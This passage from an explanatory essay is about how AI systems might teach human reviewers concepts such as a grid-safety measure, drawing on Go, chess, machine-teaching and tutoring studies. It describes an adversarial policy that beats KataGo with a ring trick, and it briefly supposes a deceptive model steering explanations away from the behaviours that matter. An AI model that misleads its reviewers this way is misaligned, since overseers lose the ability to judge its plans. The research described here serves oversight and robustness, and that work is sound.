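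Some of the improvement surely came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as an AlphaGo Zero-type program, and suggests that players copy its solutions and pass them on. But Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games have followed a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game, and in replies to opponents who had just deviated from the program's preferred moves.

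These checks rule out the crudest kind of memorising, but not all of it. A move that is not KataGo's top-ranked move may be its second, or the top-ranked move of another program the player studied with. Go players also learn local sequences, which they can play in one corner even when the whole-board position has never occurred before.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game on record. After 2016–17, that move came earlier in the game. This was still true when they added 600,000 moves by an AI program to the record as though they had been played first, so the players were not simply repeating openings from those games. New moves also improved relative to other moves. Before the programs appeared, a new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Adding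 up the study's estimates gives a gap of about 0.09 points afterwards. New moves had therefore become nearly as good as other moves, but this does not show that novelty made people play better.

All of this depends on KataGo's evaluations, which probably resemble those of the programs that professionals study with. A player who learned a mistaken preference from one of those programs could therefore be scored as having improved. KataGo turned out to have at least one serious blind spot.

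### Beating the program with a taught idea

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned only from its games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the new program. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the new program's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring.

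People could understand the trick from the games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot without computer help. He won by recognizing a kind of position that the program misjudged, since no human could beat KataGo through ordinary play. A reviewer would need a similar ability in order to catch a flaw in a superhuman plan.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the original attacker won no games against the retrained program, but won 92% after some further training, using only a slight variant of its old strategy. The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, but a new attacker still won 81% of games against the resulting program at one superhuman setting. Switching to a different type of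 neural network did not help either.

The variants differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a person finds them all about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next. By the definition used here, amateurs can have the concept of the ring, but these versions of KataGo do not have it. The idea was hard for people to find but easy to teach once somebody had found it.

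This suggests using a second AI system to teach reviewers where the first one goes wrong. In the grid example, the second system would search for faults that Q fails to predict, and the engineers would study those along with the cases that favour the plan. But the search was unusually easy in Go, because the attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, every game ended in a clear win or loss, and losing a game did no harm. Engineers could run such a search in a simulator, but they would find only the faults that the simulator reproduces.

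### What the method would need outside games

Schut and colleagues tried their method only in chess. They chose chess partly because checking whether a concept is useful is easier there than at the frontier of science or medicine. Chess players can learn concepts from positions, but Schut and colleagues expect that some other fields will need new language. Researchers already use concepts to explain medical and scientific models, but they mostly use ones that people have already named, so this work is closer to compression than to teaching.

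Suppose a model predicts better than any specialist, from eye scans, which patients will develop a disease. AlphaZero's search supplies a rejected line of play to compare with each chosen one. A model that only classifies scans has no rejected plans, so the researchers would need another source of contrasts, such as pairs of similar scans that receive different predictions. They would also have to wait, perhaps for years, to learn which patients fell ill. They could then grade the specialists' answers against what happened to the patients, a better standard than the model's output, which the chess study used.

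### Playing the move and judging the plan

The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, whereas a reviewer is given a plan and has to decide whether it is any good. Someone can get better at finding the moves without getting better at judging them. The study counted every AlphaZero solution as correct, so the scores could not distinguish a player who understood the plans from one who had only learned to predict what AlphaZero would play. Counting right moves with wrong reasoning as errors helps, but it doesn't show how the player would have judged a bad plan.

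One grandmaster's explanation hints that the players could judge moves and not just imitate them. After seeing the solution to the second puzzle above, the grandmaster explained which enemy move the quiet queen move prevents, which pawn it protects and how it prepares the later advance. These reasons may not apply in another position, so a player who understands them could check whether a similar move makes sense there.

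The first puzzle could be used to test directly whether a grandmaster can judge AlphaZero's recommendations. The queen sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on its advanced square, but loses if the pawn is still on its starting square. An examiner could show a grandmaster both positions, say that AlphaZero recommends the sacrifice in each, and ask whether it is sound. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen would approve the sacrifice in both positions.

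## Choosing the examples that teach a concept

Schut and colleagues picked chess positions in which AlphaZero's concept was strongly present, but did not tailor the selection to how a grandmaster learns. Tailoring examples to the learner is the central problem in machine teaching, the mathematical study of how to choose examples that lead a given learner to a given concept with the least teaching effort.

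### The inverse of machine learning

Machine learning finds a rule that fits given data, and machine teaching reverses this by finding data that will lead a learner to a given rule. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She can't transfer her ability to them directly, but she can choose which rocks to show them. If she knew how they generalize from samples, she could work out the best selection.

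Zhu and colleagues write the problem like this:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D)

D is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the rule that the learner forms from it. The risk measures how far that rule falls short of the one the teacher has in mind. The cost may be the number of examples or the mental effort they take, and η sets how much error the teacher will accept to save a unit of cost. To solve this, the teacher has to predict what the learner would conclude from any possible set of examples, which is a great deal to know about a person. (The same formula describes an attacker who feeds a learner misleading data.)

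In the 1990s, the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied a strict version of the problem, in which the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and the teacher must give enough examples to rule out all but the right one. The smallest number of examples that does this is called the teaching dimension.

The number of examples needed can be large even for a simple rule. Suppose the grid engineers know that at most one of 100 transmission lines is unsafe to switch out. If line 37 is unsafe, showing them that one line is enough. If every line is safe, the teacher has to show all 100, because any line left out could be the unsafe one. Reviewers will often want to be sure that a plan has no hidden exception, and a few well-chosen examples cannot give them that assurance.

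### A hundred examples, seven questions or two examples

Finding a cut-off on a line shows how much careful selection can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose Q runs from 0 to 1, and the grid rides out a fault whenever Q is at least 0.62. The engineers can read Q off a screen but don't know the cut-off, and they want to locate it to within e = 0.01.

If they study randomly chosen past disturbances, the average gap between neighbouring values of Q is about 1/n after n cases, so they need on the order of 1/e, or 100, cases.

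They can do better by choosing their own questions to ask a simulator. They try 0.5, where the grid collapses, so the cut-off must be higher. Then they try 0.75, where it survives, so the cut-off must be between the two. Each question halves the remaining range, so they need on the order of log₂(1/e) questions. After seven questions the range is 1/128, or about 0.008.

A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a collapse at 0.615 and a survival at 0.625. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 1,000 random examples or 10 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples.

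Most of the saving comes from replacing random cases with good questions. Replacing seven questions with two examples saves little more, and an engineer who questions an independent simulator doesn't have to trust the AI's selection. But asking good questions takes skill. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a pre-registered trial of teaching this skill with puzzles, such as finding the one clog in a system of water pipes by choosing where to measure the pressure. Machine-generated explanations of a good strategy did not improve people's choices or help them with related puzzles.

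The example is also easy because someone has already reduced the grid to one number. Engineers who had to judge Q from thousands of readings would have to find a boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions. The number of examples needed depends on the learner as much as on the concept. Zhu and colleagues point out that two are still enough for a support vector machine, an algorithm that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. An engineer comparing two lists of readings couldn't do that, because she couldn't tell which of the many small differences mattered.

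*Unlearn What You Have Learned* (Zhou, Nelakurthi and He, 2018) cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people tended to teach from easy examples to hard ones, rather than starting at the concept's boundary. This order makes sense if the learner still has to find out which feature matters, because clear examples and clear non-examples differ a lot in that feature.

### When the learner knows that someone chose the examples

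So far the learner has treated the examples as if they had turned up by chance. Students usually know that a teacher picked them, and can draw conclusions from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths put this into a model in 2014, which Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, summarize in two equations:

P_teacher(x | c) ∝ P_student(c | x)^α

P_student(c | x) ∝ P_teacher(x | c) × P(c)

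The teacher favours an example x in proportion to how strongly it leads the student to the concept c. A larger α makes the teacher concentrate more on the best examples. The student starts with a prior belief P(c) and considers how likely a teacher with concept c in mind would be to choose x. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation alternates between them.

Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the grid is at risk on every frozen evening or only on frozen evenings without wind. The teacher shows one windless evening when the grid was at risk. A teacher choosing at random would always show a windless evening if the narrow rule were true, but only half the time if the broad rule were true, so the student gives the narrow rule a probability of 2/3.

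But a helpful teacher with the broad rule in mind would have preferred to show a windy evening, because that rules out the narrow one. With α = 1, she would have shown a windless evening only a quarter of the time. A student who takes this into account raises the probability of the narrow rule to 4/5, and to 6/7 after another round of the same reasoning.

The extra confidence comes entirely from an assumption about how the AI chose the record. If the AI had just shown the most recent one, 2/3 would have been right and 6/7 too high. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a 2026 review of how people correct image-labelling software, warns that this kind of reasoning can lose its benefit when the actual teaching differs from what was assumed. Engineers should therefore know how the AI selects its examples before they draw conclusions from the selection.

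People seem to teach roughly as the model predicts. To convey the boundary of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside it, they tend to mark opposite corners. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when they are demonstrating it than when they are just doing it, and that even standard learning algorithms learned more from the demonstrations. An AI system's operating log records actions taken to complete a task rather than to teach it, so it may be poor teaching material even if every action is correct.

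Less is known about how people choose examples of everyday categories. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) notes that someone teaching "mammal" might pick typical examples such as dogs and cats, extreme ones such as bats and whales, or intermediate ones such as otters and elephants. It says that the way people balance typical examples against varied ones is poorly understood.

### What happened when programs chose examples for people

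In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) modelled a learner who holds one hypothesis at a time and switches at random in response to feedback. Their algorithm, STRICT, builds a lesson by repeatedly adding the example expected to improve the learner's performance most. They proved that the result compares well with the best possible lesson, then used STRICT to teach three image-labelling tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. These workers learned more than those shown random examples, but STRICT fixed the lesson in advance, so it could not respond to their mistakes.

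Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, made the lesson adaptive. Their program showed a picture, asked the learner to name its category and then revealed the answer. It used the answers so far to estimate how the learner would label the remaining pictures, and chose the next picture to minimize the expected errors. The learners, again from Mechanical Turk, studied three Chinese characters, five kinds of butterfly, four kinds of seabed life or four genera of leaves. They saw three pictures per category and then labelled ten new ones from each. Between 25 and 35 people tried each method on each set of pictures.

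| How the program chose the pictures | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Adapted to the learner's answers | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| Whichever picture the learner seemed most likely to get wrong | 66% |
| Planned in advance for a learner who makes no mistakes | 64% |
| Only the most typical pictures of each category | 58% |

The adaptive lessons beat random ones by six percentage points, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). People who saw the same typical pictures repeatedly (bottom rows) did well during the lesson but worst on the test, so reviewers' performance during a lesson can be a misleading sign of what they have learned. Lessons planned for a perfect learner used the same selection rule as the adaptive ones but did no better than random lessons.

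Examples can also show learners where to look. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) highlighted the parts of each picture that determined its category, and their participants scored higher on average than people taught by existing methods. The grandmasters were not shown which part of the board mattered.

Milli and colleagues trained a neural network to teach concepts by choosing examples. If a teacher network and a student network train together, they can develop a private code in which, for example, a picture of a giraffe means "dog". The researchers avoided this by training the student on random examples, freezing it, and only then training the teacher to teach it. The resulting lessons made sense to people. To teach "red", the network picked a big red square without a border and then a small red circle with one, so the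 two shapes had only their color in common. Forty people who saw two examples chosen by the network classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for another 40 who saw two random examples and 50% for guessing.

These gains are small compared with the drop from 100 examples to two in the threshold problem. They also come from short lessons on concepts that the researchers already understood.

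### Teaching the parts before the whole

The order of a lesson can matter as well as its content. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to sort fruit by weight using a balance scale. Some learned to merge two sorted rows into one before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. Merging is the main step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who had learned merging first sorted more accurately (p = 0.001), while machine-generated explanations of merging made no significant difference.

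However, some of the gap may come from forgetting. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned sorting first had a lesson on merging between their sorting practice and the test. The experiment also compared two orders of teaching, rather than chosen examples with random ones.

In *Teaching with IMPACT*, Trimbach and Littman (2019) give a theoretical reason to expect that building up from parts will help. Under widely accepted assumptions from cryptography, some complicated rules are impossible to learn efficiently from random examples. Trimbach and Littman proved that simple algorithms can learn several such kinds of rule if a teacher works through the parts in rounds and, in each round, withholds the examples that would confuse the learner.

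Suppose the grid is at risk when the weather is both frozen and windless, or when the northern power station is offline. To teach the part about weather, the teacher leaves out every day when the station was offline, because the grid was at risk on those days whatever the weather. Once the learner has learned that part, the teacher adds the excluded days back. The teacher never changes the facts of an example, but needs to know how the concept divides into parts. An AI that computes Q in a single pass through a network may not be able to provide that division.

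### A wrong model of the learner

The best lesson for one learner can mislead another. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner who has to estimate the slope of a line through zero from one point (x, y). This learner is cautious and shrinks the estimate towards zero:

estimated slope = xy / (x² + λ)

A larger λ means more caution. The true slope is 1, so an accurate example at x = 1 has y = 1. A teacher who believes λ = 1 will show y = 2 instead, to make up for the learner's caution. If she is right about λ, the learner estimates 2/2 = 1. If λ is actually 2, the learner estimates 2/3, and if λ is 0, meaning no caution, the learner estimates 2. The exaggerated example is also false, and Zhu and colleagues note that giving students wrong labels raises ethical questions.

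If the reviewers on a panel learn in different ways, one set of examples generally cannot teach all of them perfectly. The teacher has to decide whether to choose examples for the average member or for the one who would otherwise understand least. If every member has to approve the plan, the second choice seems safer.

### A concept the learner does not consider

Some lessons fail because the learner does not consider the right answer as a possibility. In another experiment by Milli and colleagues, with 60 people, each concept consisted of lines clustered around two lengths, such as 8 and 16 units. Each person saw two lines and then rated how likely each of five new lines was to belong to the concept. An answer counted as correct only if the person accepted both right lengths and rejected the other three.

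The teacher network had learned to show one line of each length, as a sensible human teacher would. The 30 people who saw its examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for the 30 who saw random ones. Milli and colleagues suggest that many participants expected the concept to have only one typical length, so they judged lines of in-between length very likely to belong. Someone with that expectation could reasonably conclude from lines of 8 and 16 units that the typical length is about 12.

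Johns and colleagues had found the same problem with leaves. Each genus contained several species that did not look alike, but learners often concentrated on just one. The leaf set was the only one of the four picture sets on which the adaptive lessons did not perform best.

More examples of the same kind may not help, because a learner who considers only single peaks will fit a single peak to all of them. A counterexample would help more. If the teacher showed a line of 12 units and said that it did not belong, no rule with one peak could fit all three lines. The learner would then know to look for another kind of rule, but not which kind, and it might be quicker for the teacher to say that there are two groups. Grid engineers who assume that more battery output is always safer could make a similar mistake if both very low and very high output were dangerous.

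### Forgetting

A two-example lesson also assumes that the learner remembers both examples. Zhou and colleagues designed their teaching program for a learner whose memory fades at a steady rate:

vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + gₜ

Here gₜ is the correction prompted by the latest example, and vₜ is the overall change the learner makes to the rule. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for people with better memories. If β is 0.5, an example from three steps back has an eighth of the weight of the latest one, and the learner effectively uses about 1/(1 − β) = 2 examples. The program chooses varied examples and repeats some of them.

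Zhou and colleagues tested it on 58 graduate students, who learned to tell wild from domestic animals in pictures of either cats or the dog family. The study compared four teaching methods, so only about seven students learned each animal by each method. Among the students who learned cats, only the group taught by Zhou's method labelled pictures more accurately after the lesson than during it. But a program that picks harder pictures will lower accuracy during the lesson, which makes the improvement look larger. The results are at most weak evidence that allowing for memory helps. They also concern forgetting within one session, whereas an engineer who studies Q in September may have to use it in January.

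### What a teacher of Q would need to know

The theory assumes that the teacher has the right concept. If Q is mistaken, the best possible examples will only teach the mistake faster, so the engineers need evidence for Q that doesn't depend on the lessons.

The teacher would then need to know which states of the grid look alike to an engineer. Johns and colleagues measured similarity with a neural network and assumed that people would see the pictures in much the same way. That assumption is reasonable for butterflies, but the AI might treat two states of the grid as similar because of a pattern in the timing of thousands of readings, while an engineer sees one as a calm night and the other as an emergency.

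The AI would also need to know what the engineers already believe. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher who is unsure about a student should alternate between teaching and asking the student for predictions about new cases. The AI could ask the engineers to predict the outcomes of ten past disturbances before it explains anything. If their predictions seem to be based on voltage, the most useful examples are those where voltage and Q point to different outcomes, such as a night when voltage was normal, Q was low and the grid collapsed. The records may contain only a handful of these, but a simulator could produce more if it reproduces whatever Q measures.

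Someone also has to define the teaching risk. An engineer who overlooks a coming collapse makes a far worse error than one who raises a false alarm, but a lesson that minimizes the total number of errors would treat the two as equal. The engineers and the public they serve should decide how to weigh the two errors, because the weights affect which examples the AI selects and which mistakes the engineers still make after the lessons.

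## Teaching through conversation and new words

Programs that teach by choosing examples have to infer what a learner believes from right and wrong answers. A language model can ask the learner directly, and the learner can ask questions too. Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models work, usually by inspecting their internal calculations. In what Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model being studied teaches the user about itself through conversation, using its estimate of what the user already knows.

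The model is supposed to take the initiative, for instance by clearing up a confusion the user hasn't noticed, and to teach over many turns, so that it can replace an explanation that fails. Its picture of the user may be only a remark from earlier in the conversation, such as that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves, or it may be an explicit map of what the user has and hasn't understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a model could explain a difficult idea only by luck or at great length.

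Their account of good teaching draws on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can do only with guidance. Finding that zone requires testing the same person both alone and with help. Suppose an engineer working alone can predict what the grid will do on mild days but not on freezing ones. With a hint about battery timing, she also gets windy, freezing days right, but she fails on windless, freezing evenings even with hints. The windy, freezing days are in her zone, so the tutor should work on those next. Once she can predict them unaided, hints may be enough to help her with the windless evenings.

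Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a language model with AlphaZero's chess skill talks to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model introduces a superhuman concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around what this player finds hard, and answers questions.

A conversation covers only what comes up in it, and a deceptive model could steer it away from the behaviours that matter most. Kim and colleagues therefore think that inspecting a model's internals may be better for high-stakes, safety-critical uses. Approving a plan for a power grid is surely one of those, so by their account the engineers should not learn about Q from conversation alone. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of the network while asking the model about the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain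 surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes it did not control.

Testing such a teacher is difficult because the learner's replies determine what the model explains next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Even two engineers from the same school working on the same project would have different conversations, which makes results hard to reproduce. Language models could replace human learners in early tests, but they might learn a lesson easily for reasons that don't apply to people. The same concern applies to AlphaZero's student networks, which shared their teacher's design.

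### Giving a machine's concept a name

It is hard to discuss a concept at length without a word for it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add such a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds a new token and trains only its embedding, so the new word can draw only on what the model could already do.

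Each training example contains a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. It also contains one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then solves this problem:

minimise over e the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here, e is the embedding of the new word, x is the question with the request, y⁺ is the response that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the one that doesn't. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻ and relative to its own likelihood before training.

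The researchers tried seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, including short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions, using this measure:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For example, the model's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences.

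Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what its new words meant, although it had seen no definitions in training. It described the "wrong answer" word as producing responses that lacked coherence or meaning, "like a digital shrug". Since a model can make up such a definition, the researchers used a test they call plug-in evaluation, replacing each word with its definition in the prompt and measuring whether the effect was the same. The longer definitions were summaries that a stronger model wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

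| What the prompt contained | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long definition | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym the model gave | 25% |

The 83% average is a little high because two definitions overshot their targets and offset weaker ones. Counting each overshoot as 100% would reduce the average to 78%. One word, which made the model say "like" more often, closed the whole gap, but its definition closed only 32% of it.

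Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers and were surprised that its list included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. They call such words machine-only synonyms because they work on models but don't have that meaning for people.

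A definition can therefore pass plug-in evaluation and still be useless for teaching. The long definition of the "wrong answer" word called for random words and strings of characters. It produced bad answers very effectively, but a person who learned the concept from it would look for gibberish and might miss a fluent but false answer. To find out whether a definition of Q can teach anyone, the operator would have to give it to engineers and test whether they could then sort new states of the grid.

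The researchers also chose the seven concepts themselves, so they could recognize a good definition. They came closer to a machine's own concept with a word for responses that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. This property has no obvious description in English. The word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. This suggests that a new word can capture a property people would struggle to describe, though using the word to control a model doesn't teach the property to a person.

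### What tutoring by language models achieves

Most of what we know about how well language models teach comes from ordinary education. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The pupils worked through short mathematics units on the website of Eedi, an education company, and received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. Of these pupils, 91 always received a hint written in advance. The other 74 chatted with a tutor and were randomly assigned each time to either a human working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it.

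| Help received | Correct on retrying the question | Correct on the first question of the next unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% (54.2% to 58.2%) |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% (61.1% to 71.2%) |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because pupils had to answer a question on a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on that measure, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. Both kinds of tutoring beat hints by more than 25 points on the retry but by only 4.5 to 10 points on the next topic, so much of what pupils could do just after being helped did not carry over.

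These results come from a model and a teacher working together. The supervising tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood or lost patience. Eedi also told LearnLM which misconception lay behind each wrong answer, so the model didn't have to work out what the pupil was thinking. A model teaching engineers about Q would not have this help, because nobody has a list of the misconceptions they will form.

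*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study run for the company Handshake AI, compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people who worked on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent (p = 0.015). In a test of equivalence, a low p-value is evidence that any difference is small, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. One AI tutor matched the human tutors and cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the human tutors.

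To see whether such gains last, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested people again a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, which in practice meant ChatGPT. In a test straight afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Cheating on that test may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody cheated, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0% (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence on its own, but the effect of 0.21 standard deviations is close to the average of 0.19 in 14 other studies. The students with AI access rated their own knowledge no higher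 than the others did, so asking reviewers how well they understand Q would be a poor substitute for testing them.

### Help that replaces learning

People can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library for programs that do several things at once. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of two grade points (p = 0.010), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

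The assistant ran on GPT-4o, the same model that the undergraduates had in ChatGPT, so the opposite results probably have more to do with how people used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns. In three of these, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But there were only 26 users, or about four per pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

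Contractor and Reyes found something similar. Students who used ChatGPT mainly to explain things did better than the control group on both tests. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays at the time, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the control group's. That comparison is based on about seven students, and they too had chosen how to use the tool.

Learning seems to depend on whether the learner still does the reasoning that the test will require. LearnLM's instructions required it to withhold the answer, but the highest-scoring programmers had the assistant write the code first and then asked it questions until they understood the result. The programmers without AI ran into errors and had to work out the causes, and Shen and Tamkin think that is why they learned more. Someone who pastes an error message into a chat and pastes the correction back skips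 that work.

How much effort people make also depends on what they are rewarded for. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, whereas the undergraduates had a fixed amount of time and could win money for good test scores. Engineers who need an approved plan before the first frost would be more like the programmers. The operator could change that by requiring them to submit unaided predictions instead of a report on Q, which an AI could write for them. Kim and colleagues suggest ending a teaching conversation with a summary written by the model, which would be a useful record of the lesson but not evidence that anyone had understood it.

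### Knowledge that an expert cannot put into words

A good tutor still needs something to explain, and experts often can't say how they do what they do. AlphaZero is an extreme case, since it produces moves and evaluations but no reasons. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model study experts' behaviour instead of relying on their explanations. They gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics. Each included a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to the mistake, and GPT-4o had to write down the steps behind the experts' replies. The alternative to these steps was a three-step framework that other researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors.

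Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. About 90 received the steps GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, about 90 received the experts' framework, and about 90 received no guidance. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. On the average of the two scores, novices were 0.84 points below the experts without guidance and 0.43 below with the experts' framework. Novices with GPT-4o's steps were about level with the experts, and scored 0.52 points higher than those with the framework (p < 0.01). When GPT-4o wrote its guidance without seeing any conversations, novices did no better than with the framework, so the record of what experts did was important.

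The improvement over the experts' framework was in how caring the replies were, with a difference of 0.82 points, and there was no significant difference in usefulness. The second step in GPT-4o's guidance was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from people who had read it opened with something like "Good try". The framework from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one option among many. GPT-4o may therefore have picked up a simple, useful habit that the experts didn't think to emphasize, but this is far from capturing most of the skill they find hard to explain. GPT-4o also graded the replies written with its own guidance, although a model from another company gave similar results and experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in roughly the same order. No children took part, so we don't know whether they would have learned more.

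Even so, the method could help with a system that can't explain itself. A language model could compare the grid system's decisions with those that engineers made in the same conditions, and write guidance based on the differences. This resembles the comparison between AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines, but the result would be in words, though only existing ones. GPT-4o could find "acknowledge the student's effort" in the conversations because people already had that idea. If the grid system's decisions depended on Q, it might well write guidance about voltage instead.

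All these trials taught things people already understood, such as school mathematics, GRE questions, a documented programming library and polite ways to correct a child. The examiners knew the right answers, and LearnLM's supervisors could spot its errors because they knew the mathematics. The models had presumably read many human explanations of this material. The grandmasters learned from plans that people had not devised, but they learned from unexplained examples. An AI that taught Q through conversation would have to explain something no person had explained before, and no supervising tutor would know enough to correct its drafts.

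## When a simplification is acceptable and when it misleads

An AI that teaches engineers about Q will have to leave things out. Some of what it says may be a lie-to-children, a strictly false statement that a teacher uses as a step towards a truer account. A common example is the picture of an atom as a tiny solar system, which students learn before quantum mechanics. The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart developed the idea of lies-to-children in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994) and *Figments of Reality* (1997). It reached a wider audience through *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett.

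Cohen and Stewart thought that any description a human mind can grasp must be some kind of lie-to-children. If so, reviewers will never get an unsimplified account of Q, and they need to know which simplifications are safe to act on.

A teacher can tell small children that they can't take 3 from 2, confident that another teacher will introduce them to negative numbers later. But a reviewer may have to vote on an AI's plan before anyone corrects the simplification they were taught.

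### Falsehoods that help people understand

Scientists keep some falsehoods on purpose. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls these felicitous falsehoods and argues that they give people access to features of the world that matter for the question at hand. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, uses Angela Potochnik's example of a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but the model shows why drops of different liquids have the same shape when they break off. Elgin argues that a complete calculation, if anyone could do one, would hide this pattern among details. She therefore rejects the idea that such models are just aids for limited minds.

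Veritism is the opposing view, that we should accept only what is true. A veritist has to treat the model of the drop as a useful device with no place in a finished science. She could add that physicists do understand something true in this case, that gravity makes almost no difference at the breaking point. Elgin reports that Michael Strevens defends models on similar grounds. Gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but their shape makes no difference to how a gas's pressure changes with its volume, so it is harmless to pretend they are.

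Reviewers don't need to settle this dispute, because on either view they have to know which inaccuracies affect their question. A model that assumes every car buyer is perfectly rational may predict total sales well, since individual quirks cancel out, but it won't help predict what any one buyer will do. Similarly, the regional average of Q might be enough to predict a regional blackout but give little information about the two rural districts that the plan may put at greater risk.

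### A bridge and a navigation satellite

Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but engineers use it to design bridges. For a lorry crossing at 30 metres per second, relativity increases the momentum by a fraction of about

v²/2c² = (30 / 300,000,000)² / 2 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

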